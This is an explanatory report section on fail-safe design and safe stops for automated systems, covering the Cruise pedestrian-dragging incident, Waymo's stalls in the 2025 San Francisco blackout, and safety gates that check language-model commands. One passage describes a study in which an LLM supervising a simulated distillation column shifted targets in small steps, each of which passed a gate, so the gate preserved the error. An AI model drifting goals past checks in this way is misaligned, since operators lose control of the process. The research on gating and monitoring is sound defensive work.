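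Blocking a command to a machine is therefore never neutral, because the previous command stays in force and may no longer be right. If a gateway blocks "turn left", the car goes straight on, and if it blocks "open the cooling valve", a chemical reactor heats up. The gateway's designer has to decide what the machine does instead.

Designers have to choose how a machine stops. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, so a robot arm can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. If a magnetic gripper is carrying a steel plate over someone's head, cutting its power drops the plate unless the designer has added another way to hold it.

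### The minimal risk condition

For cars, the safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. The engineering body SAE International defines it in J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving, as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. Regulators call the drive to that point a minimal risk manoeuvre.

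The word "minimal" is relative, since a car parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway is still in some danger. The best available stop also depends on the fault. A car with a failed camera may be able to reach the next exit, while one that has lost most of its steering may have to stop where it is.

Under J3016, a Level 3 system can ask a person in the car to take over, but a Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Part of a Level 4 system must therefore keep working after a fault, which engineers call fail-operational design.

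UN Regulation 157 shows how long a car's essential systems may have to keep working after a fault. It covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. When the car needs the driver to take over, it normally gives a warning and keeps driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may start slowing at once if the failure is severe. At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second warning and 160 metres while braking, so it needs working steering, brakes and sensors for about 19 seconds after the fault.

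A fail-operational car typically has a second power supply, a second way to brake and steer, and a simpler computer that can follow the lane and stop. This backup is of little use if a common-cause failure, such as one loose power cable, disables it along with the main system. If a language model plans the route, the backup must also work without the model or the gateway that checks it.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

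On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. According to Exponent, the software detected the collision but classified it as an impact on the side of the car, and it was programmed to respond by getting out of the traffic. The woman was under the car. One camera showed her legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without finding out what.

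The pull-over routine did what Cruise had designed it to do, but it relied on wrong information about what had happened. Any manoeuvre towards a safe state can go wrong in this way, and a collision increases the risk because it can damage the sensors or put a person where they can't detect them. After a collision, the car should stay where it is unless it has positive evidence that nobody is under it or in its way. There are exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, where a person looking through the cameras may make a better decision than one based on a fixed rule.

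Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision. Its recall filing estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could test its cars for years without encountering a case that rare, so it has to look for such cases through simulation and design analysis.

### San Francisco's power cut, 20 December 2025

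Two years later, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the same city. They stood still where they needed to move.

A fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. In this report's terms, the remote employee is the checker, and the car fails closed.

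This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It had begun calling cars back at around 3 p.m., but only because its own depots were losing power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Most crossings therefore went well, but a few hundred long stops in the wrong places can jam a city centre.

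SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars, and many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once.

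The city couldn't get through to Waymo either. Its emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. So the same surge delayed both Waymo's answers to its cars and the city's calls to get the cars moved.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because the rule that a car waits for an answer was a design decision that assumed cars would need help at different times.

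### Why the queue grew so fast

A simple model shows how abruptly such a queue can form. Suppose N cars share k remote employees, each answer takes s seconds of an employee's time, and a car drives for D seconds between one answer and its next request. If the employees are always busy, they give k/s answers a second, so each car gets one every Ns/k seconds. The average wait before an employee picks up the request is then about

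Ns/k − D − s,

or close to zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 employees on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The next table assumes that all 70 served only the 829 cars in the blackout, which is generous, and that each answer took 20 seconds. The driving times are invented, because Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars ask for help.

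| Driving time between requests | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Close to zero |
| 3 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute 37 seconds |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes 37 seconds |

With four minutes between requests, the employees are busy about 90% of the time and hardly any car waits. With two minutes, the average car is stopped about half the time. The real queue was probably worse than in this model, because each stopped car also blocks others. Pictures from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

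The break-even rule also has to change for a fleet of cars, because c, the loss from holding an action, is no longer fixed. One car waiting at a junction delays other drivers by a few minutes. If a hundred cars wait, some of them will be in the way of an ambulance, so c for each car rises with the number of cars already waiting.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark lights. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described further steps, including more training for its hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. Sam Cooper of Waymo said the company now keeps a line open for large events, as KTVU's *Waymo faces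 scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

In the model, halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff, so marking the region is a sensible fix. But it only helps in a blackout that someone has noticed. An earthquake could fill the streets with debris and produce just as many requests of a different kind. If the earthquake also took down the mobile network, no requests would be answered.

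The cars therefore need a rule for when no answer comes in time. A car could send its request before it reaches the junction and pull in at the kerb if it has had no answer after, say, 30 seconds. A car already in the junction should drive out slowly when its own sensors show a free path. The time limit has to apply to the answer and not just to the connection, because in December the connection was working but the people at the other end were busy. Waymo could also add a circuit breaker that suspends new trips across the fleet once the average wait passes a minute.

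### Emergency actions that need no verdict

The gate in *AuthGuard-R* blocks a robot's ordinary commands if a signature is invalid, the information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking program fails. The robot can still take a few emergency actions under narrow conditions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, or asking a person for help. The gate also returns a code giving the reason for the block, so that the robot or its operator can ask for clarification or a new, signed task.

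The paper also warns against letting the motor controller run the model's raw command if the gate crashes. Every command to the motors must pass through the gate, which must have a watchdog, a small program that detects when the gate stops running.

Whether a robot should stop, call for help, release force or return to a safe position depends on its situation. Releasing force is right if a robot arm has trapped someone's hand, but wrong if the arm is holding up a patient. Returning to a safe position means moving, and a robot with an outdated map could hit someone on the way, much as Cruise's car did. Stopping and calling for help are the safest of the four for a slow robot on a flat floor. A robot on a staircase would need another option, because it may need power and active balance just to stay where it is.

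The paper proposes this failure policy but doesn't measure what happens to a robot, or to the people near it, when the gate stops working in the middle of a task. Its experiments test whether a working gate rejects unauthorised commands, which it did in all 109 live cases where a model proposed one.

### Keeping the last accepted target

When a safety check blocks a command in a continuous process such as a refinery, the obvious substitute is the last command that passed. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested this on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by boiling them.

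Every five minutes, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) proposed purity targets for the liquid at the top and bottom of the simulated column. A conventional controller, not the model, adjusted the flows to meet them. Before new targets reached the controller, a gate copied the column's state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with those targets, and checked the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the copy broke any limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets.

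The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

| What happened after the block | Blocks |
|---|---|
| The operator's target replaced a proposal that differed from it | 318 |
| The operator's target replaced itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| The run ended, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the operator's purity target for the top product and the upper safety limit were both 99%. When the conventional controller settled a tiny fraction above the target, the copy exceeded the limit. Under one set of operating conditions, all 50 runs ended at the first step for this reason, although the model behaved well under those conditions without the gate. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly below the limit but did not test this.

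The gate limited the effects of a real fault in the model. In six of ten runs without the gate under one set of conditions, the column drifted after a disturbance, and the model began using the drifting purity as its new target. Rosenthal measured total deviation from the operator's targets over an hour. The gate reduced the median from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77.

But in the runs that Rosenthal checked, the gate never brought the column back to the operator's target within the hour. The model had moved the target in small steps, each of which looked safe over the next 30 minutes, so the last accepted target was already bad by the time the gate began to block. The same could happen with a hospital's dosing agent. If it has raised the rate in five small steps that a checker approved one by one, keeping the last approved rate preserves the error.

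Returning to a target that a person set would be safer, provided the way back is safe. Operators should also enter a default target before the agent starts, so that it has something to fall back on if its first step is blocked. The easiest repair in the study was adding one sentence to the instructions that told the model to hold the operator's target, which reduced the drift from six runs in ten to none.

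The results come from one simulated column and mainly from one model. The gate also predicted the column's behavior with an exact copy of it, an advantage no real plant can offer. The gate was built to block if its forward simulation failed, but the simulation never failed in 1,839 proposals, so the study provides little evidence about missing verdicts.

The agent may also have been the wrong choice for part of this job. The conventional controller did about ten times better than the ungated model at holding a steady target against disturbances. The model did better than the controller when the column had to move to a new target from unusual conditions. A plant could let the agent propose targets only during such changes and leave the rest to the controller, which would not need the gate's approval.

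### Who may override the machine

If a robotaxi is stuck, someone has to be able to get it moving. In 2026 the office of US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. The companies' letters show very different limits (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The last two rows of the table describe general practice, and their limits are recommendations.

| Person | May do | May not do |
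|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistants | Answer a question that the car has asked | Steer or brake; the car may reject the answer |
| Nuro's remote assistants | Give limited, structured input | Drive the car, or make it accept input that creates a risk |
| Tesla's remote operators | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it | Take control above 2 mph, or drive faster than 10 mph |
| Emergency responders | Move a stalled car, or order cars out of an area | Send the car into traffic without its collision checks |
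| Safety driver in a test car | Brake or steer at any moment | Switch off the automatic brakes to avoid false alarms |

Waymo also has a team in the United States for crashes and other incidents. It is the only remote team that can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Tesla's speed limits make sense because a remote driver sees the road late. Waymo's median delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds each way. With that delay, even if the driver reacts instantly, a car travels about 3.4 metres at 25 mph between an event and the arrival of the driver's response, compared with 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

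All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the senator's office, contrasts this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. The car could have rejected the answer but didn't. If a car asks for help because it is unsure, its own judgement is a weak check on the help it gets. For rules as clear as a school bus's stop sign, the car should have a hard limit that no remote answer can override.

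A person in the driving seat can act immediately, but only if they are watching. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, and had programmed that system to delay hard braking for a second to reduce false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to compensate, and she was looking at her phone. Delaying the brake command was a fail-open choice, although it may have looked like a harmless filter.

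Emergency responders need a way to reach a driverless-car company that doesn't depend on its ordinary call queue. California's AB 1777, whose duties for driverless cars began in July 2026, sets rules for contact between responders and fleets and lets officials send an electronic order to keep the cars out of an emergency area. At the March hearing, a city supervisor contrasted the 53-minute hold with the 30 seconds he said the law allows for answering a call.

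### Rules on safe stops and remote help

UN Regulation 157 is already binding in many countries, including the UK and EU members, but it covers only cars with a driver ready to take over. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. It would require manufacturers to make a documented safety case for the whole system, including how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. New UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice of them, so even if the draft is adopted in June, it would not bind anyone before early 2027.

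The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, sets different rules for cars with and without a "user-in-charge", a person who must take over when the car signals. A car with a user-in-charge must be able to handle the situation safely if that person doesn't respond. For a car without one, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, so a company like Waymo would have a legal duty in Britain to keep up with its cars' requests. Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. The government planned small pilot services from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

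In the United States, federal regulators can order the recall of an unsafe vehicle, but the senator's office found in March 2026 that no federal standards govern remote assistance. No rule sets a maximum delay, a minimum number of staff or a time limit for an answer. States fill part of the gap, and California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. That rule wouldn't have applied in December 2025, because the driving systems had not failed and the cars were waiting for permission.
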